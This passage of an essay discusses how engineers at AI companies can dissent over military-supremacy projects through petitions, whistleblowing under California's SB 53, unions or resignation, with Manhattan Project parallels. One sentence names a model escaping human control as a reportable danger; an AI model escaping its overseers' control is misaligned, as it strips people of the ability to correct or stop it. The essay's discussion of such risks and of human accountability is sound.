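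Internal dissent requires accurate information, allies and some courage. Szilard sent colleagues at other sites an early version of his petition, with a cover letter dated 4 July 1945. He wrote that people condemned Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, and that scientists who kept silent about the bomb would have less excuse. Turner collected about 250 signatures on a petition to Dean within a day or two and also wrote to Hassabis. Hassabis referred Turner's proposal to senior policy staff, who never evaluated it. Companies have also made dissent harder. After Maven, Google shut down many of the internal mailing lists where employees had organised. A dissenter therefore needs a deadline, because without one her employer can delay until she gives up.

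Disclosure means telling someone outside the project. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids leading AI developers to punish certain employees for reporting a serious danger to the authorities, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous channel for such reports. The protection against punishment covers only employees whose job is to deal with critical safety incidents. The danger must also be catastrophic, which roughly means it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government. An engineer could report that a model might escape human control, but SB 53 would probably not protect her for revealing that the federal government was lawfully using the model to seek supremacy.

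Federal law offers some protection to people who report wrongdoing in classified work to inspectors general or the intelligence committees of Congress. Giving the same information to a newspaper may be a crime. A whistleblower should try the lawful channels first, unless the danger is too urgent to wait, and reveal no more than the public needs to know. Publishing a government plan to dominate other countries could be justified, but it would be much harder to justify publishing the design of a dangerous AI system, because that would give more people the means to cause the same harm.

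Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old American physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb because, he later explained, he feared an American monopoly. He may have helped to shorten that monopoly, but he also strengthened Stalin and made a decision on his own that affected the whole world. An engineer who objects to one government gaining unchecked power should be equally wary of making such a decision alone.

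Collective refusal can work where one person's refusal would fail, but only if people trust each other. Turner worried that Google could break up a small group of senior staff by offering a few of them large retention bonuses. A union is harder to break up this way. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's London office, which has 1,200 employees, will soon vote on one. Its organisers want a right to refuse certain projects on ethical grounds, including technology that lets armies automate killing without restraint. Management says employees may negotiate only over matters such as holiday pay and hours. To succeed, the organisers will need support from people with very different views about war, and must be ready to strike or leave if the company ignores them. They should also limit their demands to what they personally will not build, because they have no more right than Google's board to set a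 country's defence policy.

If none of this works and the project is clearly aimed at supremacy, the engineer should leave. She loses her salary and whatever influence she had, and her resignation may do little good if nobody learns the reason. DeepMind's contracts forbade researchers to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. After Liguori published her contract, the company began considering changes. Rotblat agreed in 1944 to say he was going home because he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. He published his full account in 1985.
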